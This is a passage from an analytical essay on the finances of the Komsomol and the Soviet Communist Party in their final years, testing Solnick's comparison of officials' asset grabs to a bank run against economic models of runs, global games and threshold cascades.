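Most Komsomol businesses were much smaller. In *The Fall of the Komsomol Authority*, Aksenova and Ivanov use local archives to study the cooperatives and video salons that the Komsomol sponsored in the Smolensk region. A video salon was a room with a television and a video recorder where people paid to watch films. A Komsomol committee could supply the premises and official tolerance it needed.

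### The Komsomol's leaders protect their own share

The Komsomol's Central Committee in Moscow also went into business, investing in banks and joint-stock companies. Viktor Graivoronskii, a Moscow Komsomol official, described some of its manoeuvres in the newspaper *Moskovskii komsomolets* in April 1990. Solnick has little doubt that the leaders were trying to put the centre's assets beyond the reach of a league that was breaking up.

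Mironenko more or less confirmed this in March 1991, when he told Solnick that a republic's Komsomol committee could claim no share of the Central Committee's investments in banks or companies if it seceded. By then the Estonian and Lithuanian organisations had closed or broken away, and some of the ventures, including Menatep, had grown very large. A departing republic could have argued for a share of any money left in the common budget, but once the money was in a company's share capital, the republic would have had to prove a claim against the company.

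These investments show that the Komsomol's leaders were protecting themselves against their own branches. They do not show that Mironenko or his colleagues meant to keep the money personally, since an honest treasurer who expected half the branches to leave might have done the same. Either way, the effect on a local secretary was similar, because he could no longer hope to receive the money that the Central Committee had moved into banks.

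The Komsomol voted to dissolve itself on 28 September 1991 (*The Young and Not So Young Komsomol*, The Moscow Times), soon after the failed August coup. Vladimir Zyukin, then its leader, told a closing conference that its final duty was to begin a "civilized, legal, truly democratic transition" to a new kind of youth organisation. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the delegates were expected to divide the league's money and property among about 23 new, non-Communist youth groups.

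### The Party's income falls

The Communist Party was much richer than the Komsomol and went into business later. In February 1989 it published an outline of its budget in *Pravda* for readers who wanted to know how their dues were spent. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Party Discloses $2.7-Billion Budget* gives the main figures. Dues from the Party's 19 million members, who paid up to 3 per cent of their earnings, provided about four fifths of its income, and its publishing houses provided most of the rest. The money supported 4,625 local committees and 52,000 full-time secretaries.

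| Year | Income (million roubles) | Spending (million roubles) | Balance (million roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2,569 | 2,387 | +182 |
| 1990 | about 2,280 | about 2,000 | about +280 |
| 1991 (plan) | 1,394 | 2,494 | −1,100 |

Nikolai Kruchina, the Central Committee's administrator of affairs and in effect the Party's treasurer, gave the 1989 figures in an interview in March 1990. The Party's auditors gave slightly different ones that July. Spending for 1990 excludes a donation to Chernobyl victims. Newspapers disputed that the Party had ever made this donation.

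Despite the surplus for 1990, income from dues fell during the year, from about 800 million roubles in the first six months to about 450 million in the second. Members were leaving, and many who stayed had stopped paying. In July 1991 Gorbachev told the Central Committee that the Party had lost 4.2 million members in a year and a half, more than a fifth of the 1989 total. Some left because they disagreed with its policies. Others had joined only because their careers required it, and that requirement was disappearing.

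The Party then introduced a financial reform much like the Komsomol's. Its primary organisations had previously passed all the dues they collected to the regional committee. In March 1990 Gorbachev proposed that they keep up to half, and the Party's 28th congress agreed in July. The congress also cut the top rate of dues from 3 per cent of salary to 2 per cent of income. Alla Nizovtseva, a senior Party auditor, told the congress that some primary organisations, and even some city and district committees, had already announced that they would no longer hand over all their dues.

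By October, Boris Pugo, head of the Party's control commission, was reporting that more than a million members paid no dues and that many organisations were withholding dues for their own purposes. That month Oleg Shenin, a Central Committee secretary, said that every Party organisation needed a subsidy except those in Moscow and Leningrad. Gennadii Veselkov, who oversaw the auditing of the budget, complained that the organisations all wanted money from the centre but did not want the centre to interfere in how they spent it.

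These local officials were not necessarily enriching themselves, since a district secretary who kept back dues might have used them to pay his typist. In a few places, though, Party officials went into business on a larger scale. In Perm they set up a commercial firm that managed hotels and hired out cars, and in Tatarstan the Party headquarters ran a liquor factory.

### The "invisible" Party economy

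The Party still had large savings. In December 1990 Vladimir Ivashko, its deputy General Secretary, put its property at 4.9 billion roubles and its reserve funds at 4.4 billion. The leadership wanted to earn income from these assets and keep them from its opponents. McAllister and White note that the Party lost its constitutional monopoly of power in March 1990. That month the Central Committee secretly approved a memorandum in which Kruchina and a colleague warned that rival parties would attack the Party's property and recommended using the Party's status as a legal person to protect it.

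Much of what followed was public. The 28th congress approved commercial activity by the Party, and Ivashko told journalists that nobody had forbidden it to earn money. But a secret memorandum of 23 August 1990, usually associated with Ivashko, recommended creating an "invisible" Party economy that could survive in a market with competing parties. The memorandum was titled "On urgent measures for organising commercial and foreign economic activities of the party".

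Central Committee papers that became available after 1991 document several of the resulting deals. In June 1990 the State Bank registered a commercial bank called Rossiya, for which the Central Committee and the Leningrad regional committee had each provided 15 million roubles. That September the Leningrad first secretary, Boris Gidaspov, asked for a deposit of 500 million roubles for three years at 3 to 4 per cent interest. Six months later Kruchina agreed to 50 million for two years at 6 per cent. The Kyrgyz Party asked for 7.5 million roubles to finance a regional committee's businesses and received 4.9 million. The Moldavian Party wanted 10 million for twelve joint ventures, six of them informal.

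Kruchina appears in these papers as a cautious lender who cut the requests he received and expected interest on what he lent. The papers do not show him giving Party money to friends, but they do show that his office misled ordinary members. In April 1991, ten months after Rossiya was registered, his deputy, Nikolai Kapanets, assured a Party worker in Omsk that the Party did no banking.

In December 1991 *Komsomolskaya Pravda* printed a more alarming document, a form headed "Personal obligation to the CPSU". The signatory promised to hold money and property for the Party in secret and to return them on demand. He could easily have kept everything if the Party disappeared, since it could hardly sue him over a secret agreement. But *Moscow News* reported in 2001 that nobody had found a completed copy. The form shows that someone in the Party considered using secret trustees, but not that any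 trustee ever signed.

The Party made its last major decision about its assets on 11 July 1991, five weeks before the coup, when Gorbachev signed a resolution that let Kruchina's department set up cooperatives, small enterprises and joint ventures and place Party money in banks. After the coup failed, the Russian authorities suspended the Party and took over its headquarters, and Kruchina killed himself within days.

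### What investigators found

Prosecutors investigating the coup got their first information about the Party's finances from their inquiry into Kruchina's suicide. In October 1991 they opened a separate criminal case, which the deputy prosecutor general, Yevgeny Lisov, described to a Russian parliamentary commission in February 1992. *Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup*, a transcript edited by J. Michael Waller, contains his testimony.

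Lisov said that his team had traced almost all of the Party's roubles and real estate, worth about seven billion roubles. Buildings accounted for 2.5 billion. The rest was in bank accounts and companies, and the authorities had frozen it. The commission's written conclusions list some of the deposits:

| Where the Party had placed money | Million roubles |
|---|---|
| Avtobank | 1,000 |
| All-Army Party Commission | 700 |
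| USSR Trade Union Bank | 500 |
| Unicom Bank | 500 |
| Tokobank | 150 |
| Main Moscow Construction Bank | 90 |
| Kazakh Communist Party Bank | 34.4 |

Lisov's team found 4.5 billion roubles in assets other than real estate, close to the 4.4 billion in reserves that Ivashko had declared fourteen months earlier. This suggests that most of the declared reserves were in accounts that prosecutors could find, and that officials had not emptied them before the coup. But the two men may not have counted the same things, and the comparison excludes any money the Party never declared.

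Smaller assets were easier to take, especially once the Party had gone. Lisov described a tailor's shop that had made suits for Central Committee officials and had enough cloth for three years. The Party no longer supported it, and the new Russian state had not taken charge of it. Its staff began renting the equipment to cooperatives and using up the material, and its manager collected 20,000 roubles in bribes before investigators intervened.

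The commission also found that the Party had sent foreign Communist parties and movements more than $200 million in ten years by Lisov's count, or more than $250 million according to the commission's written conclusions. The Politburo approved the payments each year, officials drew most of the money from the state, and the KGB delivered it. The French party received $24 million and the American party $21.25 million. This was a large-scale misuse of public funds, but it had been the leadership's policy for decades and stopped in mid-1990, so it is poor evidence that officials were plundering a failing organisation.

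### The missing gold

The most famous stories about Party money concern gold and secret accounts abroad. Time's *Desperately Seeking Rubles* describes the search for them in the autumn of 1991. Pavel Voshchanov, Boris Yeltsin's press secretary, wrote in *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the Party had created its "invisible party economy" in 1988 to hide money in foreign joint ventures, but the memorandum that recommended an "invisible" economy dates from August 1990 and proposed creating one. Another article in the same newspaper claimed that the Party had sold 280 billion roubles for 12 billion dollars since the previous December.

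The second claim is hard to believe if the money was the Party's own, because the sum is more than a hundred times the Party's income for 1989. Officials could have raised that much only by taking money from the state, in quantities that should have left traces in the banking system. When Alexei Surkov, a member of the parliamentary commission, asked about similar stories, including one in which Gorbachev tried to carry roubles abroad on his plane, Lisov called them rumours because he had no reliable witnesses or documents to support them.

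Lisov was almost as doubtful about the gold. He said that Party leaders had been able to obtain gold articles, bullion and precious stones, but that he had no convincing evidence that anyone had sent them abroad. An inventory of the state's precious metals was still under way. His team had found a total of 26 million dollars in hard currency.

In his introduction to the transcript, Waller writes that the Party laundered billions of dollars through front companies. He concedes that investigators had documents for only a few million, and argues that they could not trace the rest because the Finance Ministry and the foreign intelligence service would not open their files. Lisov faced a similar obstacle abroad, where governments would release bank records only if he first named a suspect and a crime. Parliament's leadership closed the commission soon afterwards. Investigators could therefore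 have missed hidden foreign accounts, but these obstacles are not evidence that the Party laundered billions. Belykh, in *On the Task of Creating a Financial History of the CPSU*, observes that historians have paid little attention to the Party's finances and that myths have taken the place of research.

The fate of regional Party organisations' assets is even less certain, and Solnick warns that nobody may ever learn what happened to them. The Central Committee's archives record what its own treasurer did with its funds, but if local Party officials did take a great deal for themselves, most of it would not appear in the surviving central papers.

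### Which organisation broke up first?

The Party's branches began withholding dues in 1990, when the Party had already lost its monopoly on power and its members were leaving. The Komsomol's run started earlier, and Solnick attributes it to the Komsomol's own financial reform of 1987. The Komsomol introduced competitive elections for its officials only after the run had begun, so the elections cannot have set it off.

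When Komsomol secretaries opened their first businesses, the Party still had about 19 million members and a budget surplus. No Soviet republic had yet declared independence, and hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to disappear within a few years.

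## In what sense was this a bank run?

The Komsomol's early start is awkward for Solnick's comparison, because depositors seldom run on a bank they expect to survive. If local secretaries began taking their branches' money before they had any doubts about the Soviet Union, they may simply have been opportunists. Knowing how a bank run works helps to distinguish one from opportunism.

### How a sound bank can fail

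The standard model of a bank run dates from 1983. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig 2000, a reprint of the original article) shows that ordinary bank deposits have more than one stable outcome, one of which is a run. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) explains the argument with a numerical example.

A hundred people each have 1 to invest for two periods. The investment returns 2 if they hold it to the end but only 1 if they cash it in halfway. Twenty-five of them will need their money halfway, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. A bank pools the money and lets each depositor withdraw 1.28 halfway or wait and collect 1.813 at the end. The average payout is lower than from investing directly (1.68 against 1.75). Cautious people still prefer the bank, because they get more if they turn out to need the money early.

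The bank can keep its promise as long as only those 25 people withdraw early. It pays them 25 × 1.28 = 32 and leaves 68 invested. The 68 grows to 136, which gives each of the other 75 depositors 1.813. They have no reason to withdraw early, since 1.813 is more than 1.28.

If other depositors withdraw early as well, the bank must cash in more of its investments at the poor halfway value. When a fraction *f* of all depositors withdraws early, each person who waits receives

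2(1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*).

| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment to each who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.813 |
| 40 | 1.627 |
| 56 | 1.287 |
| 57 | 1.258 |
| 70 | 0.693 |
| 79 or more | 0 |

The tipping point is *f* = 0.5625. A depositor should wait if he expects 56 withdrawals but withdraw if he expects 57. If he expects everyone to withdraw, he must hurry, because the bank can pay only 78 people and those who wait will get nothing. Calm and panic are therefore both equilibria, meaning that in either one no depositor can do better by changing only his own decision. The bank's investments are sound in both cases.

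Small doubts do not start a run. A depositor who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 will still wait. Diamond concludes that when depositors are calm, a run needs an event that nearly all of them see and know that others have seen, such as a newspaper story. Even a story that many readers know is false can start a run, as long as they expect other people to act on it. For the same reason, he suggests, a bank would benefit from a large lobby, so that a queue does not reach the street.

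### One official's choice

Solnick applied this reasoning to a hierarchy of principals and agents. His model has four main elements. Property rights are ambiguous, so an agent who controls an asset can treat it as partly his. His superiors monitor him poorly. He can take the asset with him when he leaves, as he can with money or machines but presumably not with an organisation's reputation. The centre has limited power to punish him. Solnick cites the political scientist Peter Hauslohner on this last point, who regarded the near-elimination of violence against the ruling elite as a defining rule of Soviet politics after Stalin.

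A calculation with invented figures shows how these ingredients combine. An official who stays loyal will receive pay and privileges worth 12 if the centre survives, and nothing if it falls. Solnick calls getting nothing the "sucker's payoff". The official could instead defect, meaning that he stops serving the centre and uses the asset he controls for himself. The asset is worth 10 to him, but the centre will fine him 8 if it survives.

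Let *x* be the probability that the centre falls. Loyalty is worth 12(1 − *x*) on average. Defection is worth 10 − 8(1 − *x*), because he pays the fine only if the centre survives. The two are equal when *x* = 0.5. This is his break-even belief, the probability of the centre's fall at which he gains equally from loyalty and defection. In general, if loyalty pays *L*, the asset is worth *V* and the expected fine is *F*, the break-even belief is

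1 − *V* / (*L* + *F*).

| Situation | *L* | *V* | *F* | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reform | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Smaller fine | 12 | 10 | 4 | 0.375 |
| More valuable asset | 12 | 14 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Both changes | 12 | 14 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Both changes, and loyalty pays less | 10 | 14 | 4 | 0 |

The expected fine is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so weaker monitoring lowers *F* even if the law does not change. The abolition of the Central Committee's industrial departments in 1988 probably had this effect. Cooperatives and enterprise banks raised *V* by giving a director a profitable use for machines and account money that had been worth little to him. *L* fell for any Komsomol secretary who stopped expecting a Party career.

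Reform could therefore create the conditions for a run without any panic. An official who believes throughout these years that the centre has a 20 per cent chance of falling stays loyal in the first three rows of the table and defects in the fourth. His expectations have not changed, but the reforms have lowered his break-even belief below 20 per cent. A wave of seizures is thus poor evidence on its own that officials had lost confidence in the centre.

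In the last row, an official who is certain that the centre will survive gains equally from loyalty and defection, so the slightest doubt will make him defect. If loyalty is worth any less than 10, he defects even if he is certain the centre will survive. His decision then doesn't depend on his expectations, and his defection is ordinary theft (or lawful trade, where the new rules permitted it). Many of the Komsomol businesses of 1987 and 1988 may fit this case. A secretary with three years left in his post had little future income to lose, and the Komsomol's new financial rules had removed most of the danger of punishment.

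### What corresponds to the bank's reserves?

This calculation considers one official deciding alone, but a run requires each official's defection to give the next a stronger reason to defect. In a bank this happens automatically because all depositors draw on the same reserves, whereas Soviet officials mostly drew on separate assets. When a director in Leningrad moved a workshop into a cooperative, that did not reduce the number of workshops in Kharkov.

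What the two directors did share was the centre that paid and policed them. A plant that kept its profits in a cooperative left less revenue for salaries and subsidies elsewhere, which lowered *L* for officials who were still loyal. The centre's capacity to punish was also limited. If prosecutors can handle ten cases a year and each convicted official loses 16, the expected fine depends on how many officials defect:

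| Officials who defect | Chance of prosecution | Expected fine | Break-even belief (*L* = 12, *V* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 16 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.375 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.23 |

The closest counterpart to a bank's reserves is the centre's revenue and its ability to enforce its orders. Each defection uses up some of these reserves, no matter what the official has taken.

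The table also shows a difference from a bank run that Solnick's metaphor obscures. Nervous depositors always want to be near the front of the queue, but nervous officials have a reason to let others go first, because the centre can still prosecute all of the earliest defectors. A run among officials should therefore be harder to start than a run on a bank. The Soviet reforms may have removed this obstacle by making the first steps legal. Nobody had to risk prison to found the first cooperative or youth centre, and by the time officials were doing things of doubtful legality, many others were doing them too.

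A centre that understood the danger would punish the first defectors severely, even if the punishment cost more than the assets it recovered. Solnick draws on economists' models of a chain store that faces a possible competitor in every town. The chain may start a ruinous price war in the first town to keep competitors out of the others. Similarly, the centre's enforcement reputation, the shared belief that it will punish defectors even at a loss, protects far more assets than prosecutors could recover. The centre can easily lose this reputation, because officials who see one offender go free will revise their estimate of *F*.

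### Queues, freezes and insurance

Officials also had a reason to hurry, but each was competing with a few rivals for a particular asset, not with every other official for a common pool. Johnson found that managers, workers, ministries and local authorities had overlapping claims to the same plant. Whoever first placed a workshop in a company he controlled had the best chance of keeping it. A director who feared that his ministry would make the plant part of a concern had to act before the ministry did, even if no other plant in the country was changing hands.

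The most obvious objection to the metaphor is that depositors withdraw their own money, whereas the officials were employees who appropriated the state's assets, as Solnick himself notes in *Stealing the State* (1998). The difference has practical as well as moral consequences. A bank cannot fine a customer for withdrawing, so *F* is zero for depositors and the bank depends entirely on their confidence, while a state can deter even officials who have no confidence in it. A depositor's claim is also fixed at 1.28, but an official could take as much as he could control. His asset was worth 10 only if the courts and police of whatever state came next would let him keep it.

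One of the two well-known defences against bank runs is to freeze withdrawals, which economists call suspending convertibility. In Diamond's example, a bank that refuses to pay more than 25 people halfway through can always pay the others 1.813 each at the end, so nobody has a reason to panic and the bank never has to carry out the threat. But depositors may not believe the threat, because a freeze hurts people who urgently need their money, and an authority that pities them may relent. The Soviet centre could have stopped enterprises from moving money and machines into new organisations, but it would have had the same difficulty, because many of those organisations were helping plants to find supplies and keep their workers.

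Deposit insurance, the other defence, guarantees a depositor's money whatever other depositors do. The equivalent for an official would be a guaranteed income if he stayed loyal and the centre fell. With the original figures, a guarantee of 6 raises his break-even belief from 0.5 to 0.71. A guarantee of 10, the full value of the asset, removes any reason to defect out of fear.

However, someone has to provide the guarantee. Diamond explains that governments can insure deposits because they can tax, whereas a private insurer might itself fail in the run. No authority with such resources stood above the Soviet state. The most likely guarantors were the governments of the republics, which were competing with Moscow for the same assets. A republic could just as easily promise to protect officials who defected, which would raise *V* and bring the run closer.

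### Who loses from a run?

In Diamond's bank, depositors as a group lose from a run, receiving 100 between them instead of 168. They would all prefer to leave their money in, and they run only because they cannot rely on one another to do so.

The same is true of the Soviet officials only for some asset values. With an asset worth 10, an official who defects from a falling centre ends up with less than the 12 he would have earned from a surviving one. If all the officials defect, they bring about an outcome none of them wanted. With an asset worth 14, each official does better when the centre falls and nobody is left to fine him. These officials may still wait for one another, because each fears being punished alone, but they are waiting for an opportunity to defect. The losses fall on everyone else, including customers, taxpayers and workers.

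The comparison is probably weakest for officials who hoped the centre would fall. A bank can often stop a run by reassuring its depositors, but reassurance would not have stopped these officials, though a believable threat would still have deterred them. Whether officials hoped for a collapse depended on what they expected their assets to be worth afterwards, which must have varied widely. The head of a gas enterprise could hope to sell gas abroad under any government, while the director of a plant that depended on orders from a Moscow ministry might lose his only customer.

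### Panic or real weakness?

A well-known gap in Diamond and Dybvig's model is that it allows for both calm and panic but gives no way to predict which will happen. If officials could have run at any time, the model cannot explain why they ran under Gorbachev but stayed loyal under Brezhnev.

Later economists filled this gap with global games, in which each person has slightly different private information about how strong an institution is. Yildiz, in *Global Games*, introduces the idea with two people deciding whether to invest in a partnership. The same payoffs can describe two officials deciding whether to stay loyal. An official who defects receives 0. An official who stays loyal receives θ, the strength of the centre, if the other also stays loyal, and θ − 1 if the other defects.

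When both officials know that θ is 0.4, there are two equilibria, as in the bank. If each expects the other to stay, both stay and receive 0.4. If each expects the other to defect, both defect, because an official who stayed alone would lose 0.6.

Now suppose each official sees only his own estimate of θ, which contains a small error. An official whose estimate is below 0 will defect, since loyalty would leave him worse off even if his colleague stayed. If an official's estimate is 0.01, his colleague's is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is nearly an even chance that it is below 0 and the colleague will defect. Loyalty is then worth roughly 0.01 − 0.5, so this official defects too. But if officials with estimates of 0.01 defect, an official with an estimate of 0.02 faces the same odds, and so on for higher estimates.

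The chain of reasoning stops at 0.5, where the strength of the centre just offsets an even chance of being the only official to stay loyal. Officials whose estimates are above 1 stay loyal whatever anyone else does, and the same argument, working down from them, also stops at 0.5. There is therefore only one outcome for each strength of the centre, with both officials defecting below 0.5 and both staying loyal above it.

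Morris and Shin proved a result of this kind for speculators who attack a currency, in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*. Goldstein and Pauzner extended it to banks in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*. The proof is harder for banks because earlier proofs assumed that the incentive to act always grows as more people act, whereas the incentive to withdraw from a bank is highest when the bank is just about to fail. With Diamond's figures, someone who withdraws gains about 1.28 over someone who waits if 79 people withdraw, but only 1 on average if all 100 do, because the last 22 in the queue get nothing. Goldstein and Pauzner showed that there is still a single outcome, in which depositors run only if the bank's real condition is below a critical level.

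Runs in the model are still panics. In the example above, a centre with a strength of 0.4 falls because each official defects for fear that the other will, although both would have done better by staying loyal. But this fear now depends on the centre's real condition, so panic and weakness are no longer rival explanations. A small rumour will not bring down a centre with a strength of 0.9, but a slight deterioration can bring down one at 0.51.

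Goldstein and Pauzner also found that runs become more likely as a bank promises a larger early payment. In a hierarchy, the equivalent of that payment is *V*, what an official can get by leaving now. A reform that raises *V* should also raise the critical level, so a centre that was strong enough before the reform may be too weak afterwards, even if the centre itself has not changed.

The result holds only if officials cannot predict one another too exactly. An event that everyone watches at the same time can make it uncertain again whether officials will stay calm or panic. The failed coup of August 1991 was such an event, and the rush of ministries to turn themselves into concerns in the following months looks more like a classic run than anything that happened in 1988.

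### The evidence from real banks

Historical bank failures support the view that runs strike weak institutions. *Bank Failures* (2026) finds that, by observable measures, American banks that failed after a run had been about as weak beforehand as banks that failed without one. After a failure, the bank's assets covered on average only 75 per cent of its debts, including at banks that had suffered runs. Some of that loss may have come from selling assets in a hurry, but a shortfall of a quarter suggests that many of these banks could not have paid their debts anyway. The study cannot establish how often runs destroy weak but solvent banks.

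If the Soviet run was similar, the centre must have been weak before the officials acted, but by economic measures it does not seem to have been weak enough. Harrison (2001), in *Are Command Economies Unstable?*, points out that Soviet productivity grew very slowly after the mid-1970s but was still rising in 1987, and that surveys found substantial popular support for Soviet institutions. He leaves self-interested officials out of his model of the collapse. In his view, they were critical in breaking up the state once the collapse had begun, but they do not explain why it began.

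This is a fair criticism of the bank-run theory if "weak" means poor. But a hierarchy can also be weak because its leaders cannot see what subordinates are doing or will not punish them, and output statistics do not measure that. In Harrison's own model of command, a dictator must pay to monitor producers, who decide how hard to work, and one explanation he considers is that monitoring became more expensive over time. That increase would lower *F* years before it affected the growth figures.

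Soviet officials were well placed to notice such a change, which makes them more like a bank's staff than its ordinary customers. In *A Tale of Two Runs*, Iyer, Puri and Ryan (2016) studied how staff behave in a run, using records of every depositor's transactions at an Indian bank that suffered two runs eight years apart. The first run began when another bank in the same city failed because of fraud. The bank they studied was solidly solvent and had no financial connection with the failed one, and the run ended in a few days. The second run, in 2009, came after bad loans had built up and left the bank insolvent.

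Staff with deposits at the bank were less likely than other customers to run in the first episode and more likely to run in the second, when they also withdrew early. The central bank discovered the bad loans in an audit and kept the result private for several months. Staff began withdrawing their money during that time, followed closely by customers with loans from the bank and those whose deposits exceeded the insurance limit. Most other depositors waited until the central bank publicly restricted the bank's business.

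These findings suggest that insiders can tell a real alarm from a false one, and that they quietly withdraw their money before outsiders know anything is wrong. If so, Komsomol secretaries who opened businesses in 1987 might have been the first to see that nobody in Moscow was checking any more. But the findings come from one bank, where the staff were withdrawing their own savings. They risked no punishment and had nothing to gain by withdrawing unless the bank was in danger. A Komsomol secretary could profit from his branch's money whether or not the league was in danger, so his early start is weaker evidence of inside knowledge.

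### Two systems with little to sell

Besides the Komsomol, Solnick's book covers the system that assigned university graduates to their first jobs and military conscription. All three dealt with young people and broke down under Gorbachev, but they differed in what an official could take. A Komsomol secretary controlled bank accounts and buildings, while an official who assigned graduates to jobs or called up recruits had little he could move into a company of his own.

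The state had long had incomplete control over which jobs graduates took. Gateway to Russia's *How Soviet people got a job* describes the tricks students used to avoid moving to another city. Alexei Kiselev, a Komsomol district secretary in Leningrad, complained that people would "marry the monument of Peter the Great" to escape assignment. Employers could also ask for a particular graduate who had done well as an intern. Solnick likewise found that Soviet organisations had weak means of controlling their officials even before Gorbachev.

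In these cases, the break-even formula predicts that an official will stay loyal until he is almost certain the centre will fall. If he can get only 2 from what he controls, and the other figures stay at their pre-reform values, his break-even belief is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Even with an expected fine of zero, his break-even belief is still 0.83. A theory based only on valuable assets therefore implies that job assignment and conscription should have outlasted the Komsomol by a wide margin.

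There are two ways to reconcile the theory with the breakdown of all three. The first is that an official may have had more to sell than the formula allows. If he could excuse a graduate from a distant posting, or a recruit from the army, people would pay him for it in money or in kind. But nobody pays to escape a call-up that the state no longer enforces, so this kind of bribery gives an official a reason to keep the system working.

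The other explanation seems more convincing. An official who stops chasing absent recruits saves himself effort and conflict, and a recruit who stays at home takes no property from the state, but both use up the state's limited capacity to punish. If a military district can prosecute only 50 evaders, each one after the fiftieth lowers the risk for the rest, and with 5,000 evaders each has a one per cent chance of prosecution. This kind of run on enforcement can happen without saleable assets, so it fits conscription better than the image of officials carrying off property does. It may also explain why control failed in so many parts of the Soviet state at about the same time.

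Solnick's three cases cannot show how much each cause contributed. He chose three institutions that collapsed under the same leadership in the same few years, and no Soviet hierarchy that held together under similar reforms. He looked for that comparison in China.

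## Why does one defection lead to another?

Each defection in a run makes the next one more likely, which distinguishes a run from a wave of separate thefts. If it does so by leading officials to expect further defections, the run is an expectation cascade.

Social scientists have described four ways one official's defection could change another's decision. It can make defection safer by increasing the number of offenders. It can reveal that the centre is weaker than people thought, or destroy the belief that the centre punishes defectors. And it can give the defector himself a reason to keep the authorities weak.

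### Safety in numbers

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) studied decisions whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people have already made them. His main example is joining a riot, which becomes safer as the crowd grows. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before he does.

Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins in. There are now two rioters, enough for the person with a threshold of 2 to join, and this continues until all 100 people are rioting.

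If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. By the same reasoning, neither the decades of calm under Brezhnev nor the seizures under Gorbachev proves whether most officials were loyal at the time.

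An official's threshold depends on how likely he thinks the centre is to fall. In the earlier example, where prosecutors can handle only ten cases a year, an official who puts the chance at 50 per cent will defect once there are about 20 defectors. One who puts it at 37.5 per cent waits for about 40. One who puts it at 10 per cent never defects, because loyalty is worth more to him than the asset even if there is no fine.

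### Where a cascade stops

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for a cascade to reach everyone in a group of *N* people. For every number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or less. The cascade stops at the lowest *L* for which this is false. In Granovetter's second crowd, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the cascade stops at one rioter. If all 100 people had a threshold of 1, nobody would riot, because everyone would be waiting for someone else to start.

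The spread of people's thresholds, meaning how many others must act before each person joins in, can matter as much as the average. Granovetter considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds for rioting follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just below 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is just above. A reform that made a few bold officials bolder could therefore have started a run without changing how the typical official felt.

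People also pay more attention to some defectors than to others. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50 per cent stands in a crowd where 48 people are rioting and 52 are not. He knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom are rioting, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers. He therefore sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. Friendships can also block a cascade. When Granovetter's team added them to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result in their simulations was a single rioter.

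Soviet directors presumably watched other plants in their own ministry more closely than plants elsewhere. If so, a run based on thresholds should have spread unevenly, with some industries breaking up while others held together. This fits what happened in two ministries: the machine-tool ministry reinvented itself, while the metallurgy ministry wanted to keep central planning. But a simpler explanation would also fit, which is that the two ministries had different leaders.

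Macy and Evtushenko found that small mistakes can restart a stalled cascade. They drew thresholds for groups of 100 people from Granovetter's critical bell curve. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. When each person had a small chance of acting against their threshold, about 3 per cent on average, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds. Groups of ten remained unpredictable because they had larger gaps between thresholds and fewer people to make mistakes.

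The closest Soviet equivalent of such a mistake is a director who founded a cooperative only to obtain parts for his plant. Neighbouring directors could easily have taken him for a defector. The laws of 1987 and 1988 must have produced many such cases. These were not random like the mistakes in the model, because the laws prompted many directors to act at about the same time.

### Hidden preferences

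Granovetter takes people's thresholds as given and does not ask whether they know one another's. In *Now out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran based his explanation of the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe on the fact that they often don't. He argued that people hid their dislike of their governments and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. This gave the governments an "aura of invincibility", but open opposition could grow very quickly once enough people lost their fear. Kuran (1989) had already pointed to a similar case in Iran, where the Shah's fall in 1979 surprised the CIA, the KGB and even Ayatollah Khomeini.

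Kuran's theory predicts that a cascade will surprise its participants. If officials conceal their intentions, none of them can tell whether the next defector will act alone or a hundred others will follow.

It is less clear that Soviet citizens were hiding strong opposition. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, cites surveys of people who emigrated under Brezhnev and could presumably speak freely, but even they remained loyal to some basic Soviet values. Officials may have hidden something else, such as a wish to own what they managed, but a survey of emigrants might not detect it.

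Hidden preferences are also easy to claim after a collapse. Walder (1994) notes that economic stagnation, public cynicism and indifference to official ideology had existed in communist countries for decades. Scholars cited these conditions as causes of the collapse only after it happened. Not long before, they had treated the same conditions as evidence of the regimes' stability. Kuran's theory explains why a cascade could be sudden, but not why people lost their fear in the late 1980s.

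The sociologists Victor Nee and Peng Lian applied Granovetter's thresholds to Communist Party members in *Sleeping with the Enemy* (1994). According to Solnick, they argued that a Party activist's likelihood of becoming an opportunist depended strongly on how many other activists already were. They attributed this to a demonstration effect, in which opportunism spreads down from higher-ranking officials. They also thought that Soviet political reform had moved too quickly and greatly weakened monitoring.

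If subordinates were copying their leaders, the leaders should have enriched themselves first. The Komsomol fits this poorly, because its branches were already in business when its leaders moved central funds into banks and companies. The gas industry fits better, since the minister led the ministry's conversion into a concern, but he did so openly and with the government's approval.

### What a defection reveals

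A director who sees a colleague grow rich from a cooperative may learn only that it can be done, or he may also conclude that the colleague knows something about the centre. Solnick distinguishes this second effect, signalling, from Nee and Lian's demonstration effect. In his model, visible opportunism gives loyal officials new information about whether their organisation will survive, and so about their risk of ending up with nothing.

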